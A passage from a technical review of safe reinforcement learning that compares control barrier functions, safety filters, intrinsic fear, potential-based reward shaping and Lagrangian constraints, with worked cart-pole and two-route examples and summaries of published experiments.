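A separate speed limit does not solve the problem, because the highest safe speed depends on the pole's angle and direction. At 11 degrees, the pole can safely move away from upright at only about 36 degrees per second, but it can move back much faster. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that separate limits on angle and speed can keep an agent within bounds while it fails at its main task.

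Control barrier functions link position and speed. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a pole leaning to the right, $h = 12 - \theta$ gives the number of degrees left. The condition is

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The pole may move towards the limit, but the allowed speed shrinks with the remaining margin. With $\alpha = 5$ per second, the pole may fall at up to 30 degrees per second at an angle of 6 degrees, 5 degrees per second at 11, and not at all at 12. If the condition always holds, the margin never falls below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which stays above zero. Control engineers call a set that the system cannot leave in this way forward invariant.

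The shortfall in the condition can serve as a penalty:

$$p = \max\left(0,\ -(\dot h + \alpha h)\right)$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the motionless pole at 6 degrees has no shortfall, while the one falling at 100 degrees per second has a shortfall of 70. The penalty therefore applies well before the falling pole reaches the limit.

The constant $\alpha$ has to suit the motor. With $\alpha = 15$, the condition would allow an upright pole to fall at 180 degrees per second, but a full push can keep the pole within the limit only if it falls at about 133 degrees per second or less. A low $\alpha$ avoids this problem but rules out many movements the motor could handle safely.

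### Why a force-driven pole needs a second derivative

A penalty can use this shortfall directly, because the learning algorithm can trace a later penalty back to an earlier push. A safety filter has to choose an acceptable action immediately, and the condition does not help because $h$ and $\dot h$ are the same at that instant whichever way the agent pushes. The agent's force on the cart changes the pole's acceleration, while $h$ depends only on the angle and $\dot h$ only on the speed.

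A higher-order control barrier function applies the condition twice. The first expression, $\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$, becomes a quantity that must itself stay positive, so the filter requires $\dot\psi + \alpha_2\psi \ge 0$. Written out, this is

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\, h \ge 0$$

The second derivative $\ddot h$ contains the pole's acceleration and therefore the force. If $h$ and $\psi$ both start positive and the condition always holds, they stay positive.

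Suppose the pole is at 6 degrees and falling at 20 degrees per second, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 5$. To meet the condition, the pole's fall must decelerate by at least 50 degrees per second squared. Without a push, it would accelerate by about 94 degrees per second squared, so the motor must push the cart in the direction of the lean with at least 1.7 newtons. If the pole were falling at 100 degrees per second, the required deceleration would be 850 degrees per second squared, which is more than the motor can supply, so no available action would satisfy the filter.

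The same difficulty arises with a wheeled robot that drives at a fixed speed and avoids obstacles by steering. Turning the wheel does not immediately change the robot's distance from the obstacle. *Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) avoids a second derivative by measuring the distance from a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre. That point moves sideways as soon as the robot turns, so steering appears in the first derivative. The safety distance is enlarged by the same offset so that the robot itself still keeps clear.

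### Adding the whole condition to the reward

Nilaksh and colleagues add the entire expression $\dot h + \alpha h$ to the task reward, rather than the shortfall, so the agent gains reward deep inside the safe set and loses it outside. They estimate $\dot h$ from two successive states, so they need no model of the robot. One of their barriers is quadratic and, with suitable scaling, equals $1 - (\theta/12)^2$ for the pole. The other uses exponentials to stay nearly flat inside the limits and drop sharply outside them, so that the agent can explore the safe region freely.

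Adding the whole expression to the reward weakens its response to speed. The changes in $h$ over an episode largely cancel, because the agent loses points as the pole falls towards the limit and regains them as the pole moves back. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, including $\dot h$ has almost the same effect on the total return as raising $\alpha$ by 0.5. The speed term can still help during learning, because it gives the agent earlier feedback. The shortfall penalty does not cancel, because the agent regains no points when the pole moves back from the limit.

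A second weakness appears when the designer limits several quantities at once. Nilaksh and colleagues add up the barriers, so a wide margin on one limit can hide a violation of another. If both barriers are quadratic and scaled to a maximum of 1, a cart in the exact centre contributes 1 and a pole at 13 degrees contributes −0.17. The sum is 0.83, which looks safe even though the pole is past its limit.

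In tests that included the cart-pole and a simulated humanoid, Nilaksh and colleagues report that learning converged 1.4 to 2.8 times faster than with the original reward, and that the motors needed as little as 50–60% of the effort. These results concern learning speed and efficiency, and the paper is inconsistent about safety. They state that the method inherently satisfies the constraints, but later concede that it offers no safety guarantee and does not make training safe. The later statement is right, because the agent can still accept a worse barrier term in exchange for more task reward.

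### Learning where danger begins

The penalties described so far require the designer to know the limit and write a formula for it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) require only that someone recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. A classifier then learns which states tend to come shortly before one.

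One purpose of penalties that grow near a boundary is to stop agents from repeating old mistakes. A deep Q-network (DQN) agent estimates the value of each action with a neural network trained on a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids crashes, examples of crashes disappear from the store. The network can then stop assigning low values to actions that cause crashes, and the agent starts crashing again. A large fixed penalty does not prevent this, because the examples that carry it disappear too.

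Intrinsic fear keeps a permanent record of dangerous states:

1. When a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the states from the last $k_r$ steps before it as dangerous. It stores earlier states in the episode as safe. The number $k_r$ is the fear radius.
2. A second network, the fear model $F$, learns to tell the two groups apart. Half of its training examples come from the dangerous group and half from the safe one.
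3. The agent's reward becomes $r_t - \lambda F(s_{t+1})$, where $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and the fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The program raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero.

The first test was a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest next to the edge, where the player can fall off. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but after further training it always moved right. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, all the agents stopped falling off within 14 runs.

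The cart-pole needed a larger radius. With a radius of 5 steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five steps, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds, and the agents did far better than ordinary DQNs. In the more successful runs, the fear model often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the penalty rose gradually, like a barrier function.

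The tests of intrinsic fear also included three Atari games, in which each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary agents. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary agents never scored within the time allowed, while those with fear learned quickly. In Seaquest, agents with fear scored considerably higher but died about as often as ordinary agents, so a safety penalty can raise the task score without reducing the failures it is meant to prevent.

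Fear can also reduce the agent's task reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lipton and colleagues prove that the average loss per step is at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of time that the best policy spends in the danger zone. If that share is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with the Atari setting of $\lambda = 0.5$, and at most 0.4 with $\lambda = 40$. With $\lambda = 40$, the bound stops being useful once the share reaches 2.5%, because it is then at least 1, the maximum reward per step.

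The fear model overestimates danger because it is trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples. If 1% of the states that an agent visits are dangerous, the correct probability for a state that gives no clue either way is 1%, but the model will output 50%. Its output is therefore a relative score, and the agent may avoid ambiguous states that are nearly always harmless. Lipton and colleagues prove that the harm from classification errors shrinks as the data grow, but their proof measures errors over the states that the agent visits, while the classifier learns from the balanced mix.

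The labels also depend on the policy that produced them. An agent just starting to learn may drop the pole from a position that a trained agent could easily recover from. That position stays labelled as dangerous, so the penalty may reflect the early agent's lack of skill.

Other methods can learn a control barrier function without the robot having to crash. In *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) train a classifier on safe and unsafe positions detected by a laser scanner, and use the dividing line as the barrier. They tested the method on a simulated robot. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) learn the function from recordings of safe behaviour, for example by a human operator. They prove that the learned function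 is valid under certain conditions, including enough data and known bounds on the errors in the model of the robot. Intrinsic fear works without such a model but lacks a comparable proof.

### Filter, penalty or fading assistance

*Guided by Guardrails* compares a barrier used as a penalty with the same barrier used to correct actions. A simulated robot drives at 0.2 m per second in a 1.5 m by 1.5 m arena, and the agent controls only its rate of turn. The start, the goal and one obstacle have random positions in each episode. The robot gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision, but it can drive through the obstacle and continue the episode.

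Guerrier and colleagues chose this arrangement to imitate damage that builds up over time. Their description implies that the penalty applies at every step. If so, a robot crossing straight through the middle of the obstacle would lose about 400 points, because each has a radius of 0.2 m and the crossing takes about 40 steps. Reaching the goal earns 10 points.

Four versions were trained with ten random seeds each, for 5 million steps, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. The barrier became active when the robot came within 0.45 m of the obstacle, 5 cm before contact.

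| Version | Role of the barrier in training | Result with the barrier switched off |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | None | Did not reach the goal; sometimes collided |
| CBF Filter | Replaced the agent's action near the obstacle | Reached the goal but drove through the obstacle |
| CBF Reward | Penalised differences from the barrier's action | Learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle |
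| CBF Decay | Blended its action with the agent's, with less influence over time | Reached the goal and learned to avoid the obstacle |

The filter made learning possible because it kept the robot out of the region where the penalties accumulated. But the agent never experienced those penalties, so it did not learn that the obstacle was bad. Its value function was high even inside the obstacle when the robot faced the goal. With CBF Decay, the agent first learned to reach the goal while the filter protected it, then learned about the obstacle as the protection faded. It also learned to drive out of the obstacle after a collision, without being programmed to.

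The failure of CBF Reward is weaker evidence against barrier penalties in general. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, so it had little to learn from even without the penalty. Part of the penalty was for not slowing down, although the agent could not control its speed. The paper also prints the penalty without a minus sign, which would make it a reward if the program did the same. This penalty measures disagreement with a filter, so a logarithmic barrier or a direct penalty on the shortfall might have done better. The experiment does show that when rewards are rare, an agent trained with an added safety penalty can fail to learn anything useful.

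CBF Decay's success is more convincing because the results are averaged over ten seeds. However, the main measure was total reward, and the paper does not report a separate collision rate. Guerrier and colleagues also ran ten trials on a four-wheeled robot, using cameras to track its position. The paths closely matched the simulation, but all ten came from one trained policy.

### Whether a barrier penalty is intrinsic

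The agent computes a penalty on the pole's angle from its own sensor reading, but a designer sets the 12-degree limit. If somebody fitted a longer pole and the safe limit changed to 8 degrees, the penalty would still be based on 12 degrees until a designer updated it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, a 2025 paper that uses fear as a reward, defines intrinsic rewards as products of the agent's internal model of the world, so a hand-written barrier does not qualify as one.

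Intrinsic fear fits the term "intrinsic reward" better, because the agent learns the extent of the danger zone from its own experience. Somebody still has to define a catastrophe, but even empowerment depends on a designer's choices, such as the sensors and the horizon. Lipton and colleagues compare their method to classic work on intrinsic motivation, with penalties for catastrophes in place of bonuses for novelty.

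The difference is therefore one of degree. Still, calling a hand-set barrier "intrinsic" is misleading because it suggests that the agent discovered the danger itself. Intrinsic fear would also be a fairer comparison for empowerment than a logarithmic barrier, since intrinsic fear and empowerment can both be learned from experience.

### What a filter can guarantee

A penalty never guarantees that the agent will stay inside the boundary, however steeply it rises. A constraint that a policy provably satisfies, or a filter that corrects every action, can give such a guarantee under stated conditions. A control barrier function does so only if the system starts inside the safe set, every state it can reach has an available action that satisfies the barrier condition, and the model and sensor readings are accurate enough.

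Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, work out what happens when a filter acts in steps, as any computer does. The condition becomes

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_k)$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 5$ and steps of 0.02 seconds, $\rho$ is about 0.9, so each step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. If the program instead applies the continuous rule at each step, the margin can fall below this bound by an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. Their proof covers a system whose velocity the agent sets directly. A force-driven pole would need further analysis.

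Yang and colleagues combine a filter with a barrier reward during training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions, and then remove the filter before using the policy on a G1 humanoid robot. This avoids the problem that Guerrier and colleagues found with their filter, and it saves computation on the robot. But the filter's guarantee no longer holds once the filter is removed, so the policy's safety has to be established by testing.

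A filter can also enforce the wrong boundary. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares a shaped reward with a shield, a type of safety filter, on a cart-pole task that never ends. Both were meant to keep the cart within the range where it earns points. With the correct range of 2.4 m on each side, both greatly improved learning. When the range was inaccurate, the shield blocked too many useful actions and the agent earned less on average than with the shaped reward. An agent with a penalty can learn to cross a limit when the task reward favours doing so, which helps if the limit is too strict but also means that the agent can cross a correct one.

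## How the weight on a safety term changes the best policy

The weight on a penalty or bonus determines how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a crash or to keep its options open. In a small example, we can use simple arithmetic to find the weight at which the best policy changes. We need experiments to find out whether a learning algorithm learns the best policy.

### A short risky route and a long safe one

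Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a 20-step route with a 10% risk of a crash, or by a 30-step route with no risk. A crash ends the run. The goal earns 1 point and the discount factor is 0.95, so reaching the goal after $n$ steps is worth $0.95^n$. If a crash costs nothing, the two routes are worth

$$V_{\text{short}} = 0.9 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 0.323, \qquad V_{\text{long}} = 0.95^{30} \approx 0.215$$

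and the short route is best. Now let a crash cost $c$ points, and assume that it happens halfway, after 10 steps. The long route becomes best when the expected penalty exceeds the short route's advantage:

$$0.1 \times 0.95^{10}\, c > 0.108 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > 1.80$$

The crash penalty therefore has to be almost twice the reward for reaching the goal before the best policy avoids crashing. The change is abrupt. With a penalty of 1.7 points, the best policy crashes in 10% of runs, just as it does with no penalty, but with 1.9 points it never crashes. A designer who tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 could wrongly conclude that the penalty has no effect.

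The threshold depends on details that a designer may not know in advance.

| Change to the example | Crash cost at which the long route becomes best |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Crash happens on the first step | 1.14 |
| Crash happens on the last step | 3.01 |
| Risk is 1% instead of 10% | 23.4 |
| Goal is worth 10 points | 18.0 |
| Discount factor is 0.99 | None needed |

The last row shows that the discount factor also has a large effect. At 0.95, ten extra steps reduce the value of the goal by 40%, so without a penalty the robot should accept a crash risk of up to 40% to avoid those steps. At 0.99, they reduce it by less than 10%, and the long route is already slightly better (0.740 compared with 0.736). Two experiments with the same penalty but different discount factors therefore test different trade-offs.

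### A bonus that makes finishing unattractive

Empowerment usually enters the reward as a bonus at every step. Suppose each step before the goal earns $\beta E$, where $\beta$ is the weight and $E$ the empowerment, while reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. An agent that finishes after $n$ steps gets

$$V_n = \beta E\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n = \frac{\beta E}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(1 - \frac{\beta E}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

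The first term on the right is the value of never finishing. If the bracket is positive, finishing adds to that value, and the agent should finish as soon as it can. If the bracket is negative, finishing reduces the value, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. The bracket changes sign when

$$\beta E > 1-\gamma$$

which is 0.05 in this example. An open grid cell has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, so a weight of about 0.022 is already enough to make the agent loiter. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.004. A more patient agent takes fewer risks to save time but is also easier to distract with a steady bonus.

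This derivation assumes that the bonus is the same in every state, the agent can carry on forever without crashing, the episode has no time limit, and the bonus stops at the goal. If the bonus varies, the agent can wait wherever it is highest, so the condition applies to the best place to wait. If there is a time limit and the agent knows how much time is left, the best plan above the threshold is to wait and reach the goal at the last moment. If the episode continues after the goal with the same bonus, the agent has no reason to wait.

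A constant bonus also affects the choice of route, because a crash ends the bonuses. With no explicit crash penalty, the long, safe route becomes better than the short one when each step earns more than about 0.032 points. Above 0.05 points per step, finishing the task is no longer the best policy. If empowerment is 2.32 bits everywhere, the agent takes the safe route and completes the task only when the weight is between about 0.014 and 0.022. Because empowerment doesn't vary in this calculation, the bonus works only by making survival worth more, as in the cart-pole task.

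Designers of walking robots often add such a constant on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human movement, uses one to discourage premature endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) warns that if the constant is too large, the agent exploits it and neglects the other rewards.

### A penalty that makes failing attractive

A penalty at every step can have the opposite effect. Suppose each step before the goal costs $k$ points, and the agent can end the episode immediately by crashing, at no extra cost. Crashing at once is worth 0. Continuing to a goal $n$ steps away is worth less than that when

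$$k > \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is about 0.028 points per step if the goal is 20 steps away and 0.014 if it is 30 steps away. At a penalty of 0.02 points per step, the best policy for a robot 20 steps from the goal is to carry on, but at 30 steps it is to crash, even if the route is safe.

The designer can remove this incentive by making the penalty for a crash larger than $k/(1-\gamma)$, the total penalty for continuing forever. For $k = 0.02$, that is 0.4 points. A barrier penalty that is zero throughout the safe region can create the incentive only if the agent has already left that region. A penalty on low empowerment can create it if the designer measures the shortfall from the highest possible value, because nearly every state is then penalised.

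Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations, have studied both effects. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a test with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or move to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that favours ending early does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

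*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found the same biases in grid tasks. Agents with only positive rewards failed to learn the tasks, and every episode ran to the time limit. In a task that could end in several ways, agents with only negative rewards had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could take either sign. Short episodes alone are therefore poor evidence that an agent is more efficient.

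### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported a well-known failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

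The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a simpler version. The agent loses 1 point on every step, gets 3 extra points for a step towards the goal, and gets 100 for reaching it. A step forward and a step back add up to a gain of 1 point, so without discounting, the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the term

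$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a path of $n$ steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. The final term is zero if the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. In an endless task with bounded potentials, the term vanishes because $\gamma^n$ shrinks to zero. The added rewards therefore shift the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. In Klassen's example, a potential that rises by 3 per step gives 3 points for going forward and takes away 3 for going back, so going back and forth only loses points.

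Shaping can still make learning faster. If the potential of each state equals the best return available from it, all the shaped values become zero, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer usually cannot calculate that return but may be able to estimate it, for example from the distance to the goal.

Because of this cancellation, potential-based shaping cannot make the robot take the safer long route. Suppose a place on the short route, just before the possible crash, has a potential of −5, while all other potentials are zero. The robot loses 4.75 points when it enters this place and gains 5 points when it leaves one step later. After discounting, these amounts are equal. The robot regains the points even if it leaves by crashing, because the crash ends the episode in a state with zero potential. The short route is therefore still worth 0.323 and the long one 0.215.

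If the crash state itself had a potential of −5, the final term would not vanish. The crash would then carry a penalty of 5 points, well above the threshold of 1.80, and the robot should take the long route. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how such a mistake can also ruin the task, using an example in which one goal is worth 0 points and has a potential of 1,000, while another is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped reward is higher for the goal worth 0. A designer who wants to change the best policy should therefore state the crash penalty openly, so that others can check it.

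Using empowerment as a potential, with $\Phi = \beta E$, would stop the agent from loitering. An agent that stays in the same state would lose $(1-\gamma)\beta E$ points per step instead of gaining $\beta E$. But empowerment would then affect only how the agent learns, and the best policy would be exactly as safe as with the task reward alone.

Later work has extended the idea to more complicated intrinsic rewards. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) deals with episodes of finite length, where the agent can influence the final state and therefore the leftover term. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes such methods as "plug-and-play" because they can convert many existing intrinsic rewards. The conversion is useful when the intrinsic reward only aids exploration, but it removes the intended effect if the designer added the reward to make the final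 policy safer.

The conversion is also easy to get wrong. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports an error in the proof of a 2015 method that learns a potential from arbitrary advice. The method failed to find the best policy in a four-cell grid when the advice was to move away from the goal. The paper's correction restored the guarantee but made learning slower, even with good advice.

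In practice, researchers sometimes give up the exact guarantee for more stable training. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, left the discount factor out of the shaping term, although they kept a discount of 0.99 elsewhere. The difference between the two versions is

$$\left[\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] - \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

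At that discount, the agent still receives 1% of the potential as an ordinary reward at every step. A small change to the formula can therefore give the potential some influence over the best policy again.

### Multiplying instead of adding

One alternative to a fixed weight is to let the penalty scale the task reward down. Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, use

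$$r = r^{+}\exp\left(-\frac{\|r^{-}\|^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $r^{+}$ combines the positive rewards, $r^{-}$ combines the penalties, and $\sigma$ sets how strongly the penalties count. With $\sigma = 1$, a penalty of size 1 reduces the reward to 37% of its full value, and a penalty of size 2 reduces it to about 2%. Their four-legged robot was learning to jump, and they worried that with added penalties it would settle for standing still, which keeps the penalties for energy and acceleration low.

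One practical advantage of multiplication is that doubling all the positive rewards doubles every total, so the best policy stays the same. With an added penalty, doubling the task reward halves the penalty's relative importance. The product also cannot be negative as long as $r^{+}$ is positive, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode early. But a positive reward at every step can still encourage the agent to prolong the episode.

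The main weakness of multiplication appears when the task reward is rare. In the two-route example, the robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal, so a crash halfway only scales down a reward that is already zero, and the short route remains best however small $\sigma$ is. The method needs a task reward when the danger occurs, and even then the penalty for a crash cannot exceed the rewards that the agent loses. Atanassov and colleagues compared versions with and without their training curriculum and special starting positions, but they did not compare multiplication with addition, so their successful jumps are not evidence that multiplication works better.

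### A weight that falls during training

A designer can also start with a high weight and reduce it, as Rifel proposes. Behboudian and colleagues do this in a method called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. In episode $e$ it normally chooses the action with the highest

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \xi_e\, Q_{\text{advice}}(s,a)$$

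where $\xi_e$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. The constant $C$ sets how long the advice lasts. Because the advice affects only the choice of action, it never alters the task values themselves.

In the four-cell grid, the agent found the best policy even with bad advice. In a larger grid and on the cart-pole, good advice made learning faster. These results depended on a suitable $C$. In the four-cell grid, the best $C$ was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer needs some idea of the quality of the advice before choosing $C$.

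If the weight ends at zero, the best policy is again the one that is best for the task alone. A robot that began with a crash penalty of 5 points would take the long route at first, but once the penalty fell below 1.80, the short route would be best again. The robot might keep taking the long route if it had stopped exploring, but that would be incomplete learning, which further training could undo. Rifel's plan therefore needs either a final weight above the threshold or a task reward that already penalises crashes enough. Guerrier and colleagues met the second condition when they tested a fading filter, because their task reward still included a collision penalty after the filter was gone.

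### A weight chosen by a second optimisation

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let a program choose the weight. For a task reward $r$ and an added reward $f$, the agent learns from

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

where $z_\phi$ can give a different weight to each action in each state. Training alternates between two stages. The program first holds the weights fixed and improves the policy on the combined reward. It then changes the weights in the direction that should make the resulting policy earn more of the task reward alone. The hard part is predicting how a change in the weights will change the policy, and Hu and colleagues offer three approximations that differ in accuracy and computing cost.

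The method can reduce the weight of a harmful reward or even reverse its sign. This is a problem for safety because the method would treat a safety penalty as harmful if it lowered task reward. In the two-route example, the short route earns more task reward, so the second stage would favour a crash weight below 1.80.

Hu and colleagues' cart-pole test avoids this conflict because its only task reward is −1 when the pole falls, so doing the task well is the same as avoiding failure. In tasks where the two differ, the second stage would have to count violations as well as task reward, and the designer would again have to decide how much weight to give a violation.

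### A multiplier that rises with violations

A Lagrange multiplier replaces that decision with a limit on violations. Let $J_r$ be a policy's expected task return, $J_c$ its expected violations per run, and $d$ the highest acceptable value of $J_c$. The agent maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

while the program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training:

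$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

The multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the multiplier changes.

In the two-route example, suppose the limit is one crash in 20 runs, so $d = 0.05$, and let $\eta = 1$. If a crash counts the same whenever it happens, the long route becomes best when the multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 1.08. The earlier threshold of 1.80 was higher because that calculation discounted the crash by ten steps. The multiplier starts at 0, so the robot takes the short route and crashes twice as often as the limit allows. Each round adds 0.05, so after 22 rounds the multiplier reaches 1.10 and the robot switches to the long route. Its crash rate then drops to zero, the multiplier falls to 1.05, and the short route becomes best again.

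From then on, the robot alternates between the two routes. Its average crash rate is 5%, exactly at the limit, but its policy at any moment has a crash rate of either 10% or 0%. If the designer stops training when the rate is 10%, the final robot breaks the limit. With 100 runs per round, the robot would also crash about 220 times during the multiplier's initial rise, before it first switched routes. A larger $\eta$ shortens this phase but makes the later swings in the multiplier larger.

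### Constraints or fixed penalties

The main argument for constraints is that people can judge a limit of one crash in 20 runs more easily than a penalty of 1.80 points. The limit keeps its meaning if the designer changes the goal's value or the discount factor, whereas the right penalty may change completely.

A constraint can also select policies that no fixed penalty singles out. With a limit of 5%, the best policy chooses each route half the time and is worth about 0.269. Under a fixed penalty, the best policy always takes the short route on one side of the threshold and the long route on the other. Exactly at the threshold, the two routes and every mixture of them are equally good, so the agent has no reason to stay within the limit.

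However, a designer may not want that mixture. A completely safe route exists, yet the constrained robot takes the risky one half the time because crashes within the allowance carry no penalty. A fixed penalty of 2 points would make the robot avoid all crashes. If the limit is zero and a safe policy exists, a large enough penalty is simpler than a constraint and leads to the same best policy, in line with the result that Massiani and colleagues cite.

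That argument is weaker if every route carries some risk. Suppose the long route has a 0.1% chance of a crash halfway along. With a penalty above about 460 points, the robot's best policy is never to set out. A limit of zero crashes has the same effect, while a limit of 0.1% lets it take the long route. If the designer sets a limit that no policy can meet, the multiplier keeps rising until avoiding crashes outweighs the task almost entirely. So the designer still needs some idea of the lowest achievable crash rate before choosing a limit.

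## What experiments with different weights found

Researchers have compared several weights for empowerment in two navigation studies, for predictive information on a cart-pole and two six-legged robots, and for penalties in many benchmark tasks. Some of these experiments measured safety, while others measured only learning.

### Empowerment in the maze with two tunnels

In the maze built by Zhao and colleagues, a narrow tunnel gives a short route to the goal and a wider tunnel gives a longer one. The agent's reward is

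$$R(s,a) = \mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}} + \beta\,E(s)$$

so it gets 1 point for reaching the goal and $\beta$ times its estimated empowerment at every step. Empowerment has a horizon of five steps here. Zhao and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for a million steps at several values of $\beta$, and chose a discount factor of 0.95 after a search over settings.

Estimated empowerment was lower in corners and inside the tunnels than in the open. As $\beta$ increased, the agent preferred the wider tunnel more strongly and took longer to reach the goal.

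No accident can end the episode in this maze, so a constant bonus could make the agent loiter but would never make the longer route the best way to the goal. The agent did change its route, which suggests it responded to differences in empowerment between places.

The range of suitable weights may be narrow. Suppose the short route takes 40 steps and the long one 60, and the long route has 10% more empowerment at each step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the long route becomes best when the bonus on the short route exceeds about 0.023 points per step. Above about 0.045 points, the agent does better by waiting in the wider tunnel than by finishing, so doubling a suitable weight can keep it from finishing.

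Zhao and colleagues show the change of route in a set of drawn trajectories, but they do not report how many training runs ended with the agent choosing each tunnel, or how often it touched a wall. Touching a wall does no harm in this maze. The experiment shows that empowerment can make an agent prefer a roomier route, but it is not evidence of fewer accidents.

### C-STEP in a maze and on a simulated drone

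Daubt and Redder tested the same kind of choice with C-STEP, which multiplies the task reward by the logarithm of the space the robot can reach without a collision. In their maze, the agent applies a force to move a ball. With the task reward alone, the agent took the short, narrow path and collided more often, while with C-STEP it took the wide path. Again, the paper shows the paths but gives no collision counts.

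They do give numbers for their second experiment, in which a simulated drone flies through a space 5 m long, 2.5 m wide and 2 m high, past an obstacle whose width and position change in every episode. The drone receives its distance from the goal, its velocity, and readings from a 180-beam laser scanner. The task reward at each step is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres, so it is 1 at the goal and about 0.14 when the drone is 2 m away. A collision ends the episode, so even the drone without C-STEP loses future rewards if it crashes.

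Daubt and Redder compared four agents on 100 maps. The coefficient $c$ sets the degree of caution, with lower values meant to be safer.

| Agent | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle | Reduction in time spent within 0.3 m of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 82% | 6.56 s | – |
| C-STEP, $c = 10$ | 89% | 6.91 s | 19% |
| C-STEP, $c = 1$ | 92% | 7.77 s | 43% |
| C-STEP, $c = 0.5$ | 99% | 7.63 s | 53% |

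The reduction was larger very close to obstacles. Time spent within 0.1 m of an obstacle fell by 73% with $c = 1$ and by 86% with $c = 0.5$. Time within 0.5 m fell by only 3% and 19%, respectively, perhaps because a drone in a space 2.5 m wide can rarely stay 0.5 m from everything.

The safest drone, with $c = 0.5$, took 16% longer than the one without C-STEP, and the drone with $c = 1$ took 18% longer. The drone with $c = 0.5$ was therefore both safer and faster than the one with $c = 1$, although the 0.14-second difference in their times may be noise. If the average times leave out drones that crashed before clearing the obstacle, they also compare different sets of maps.

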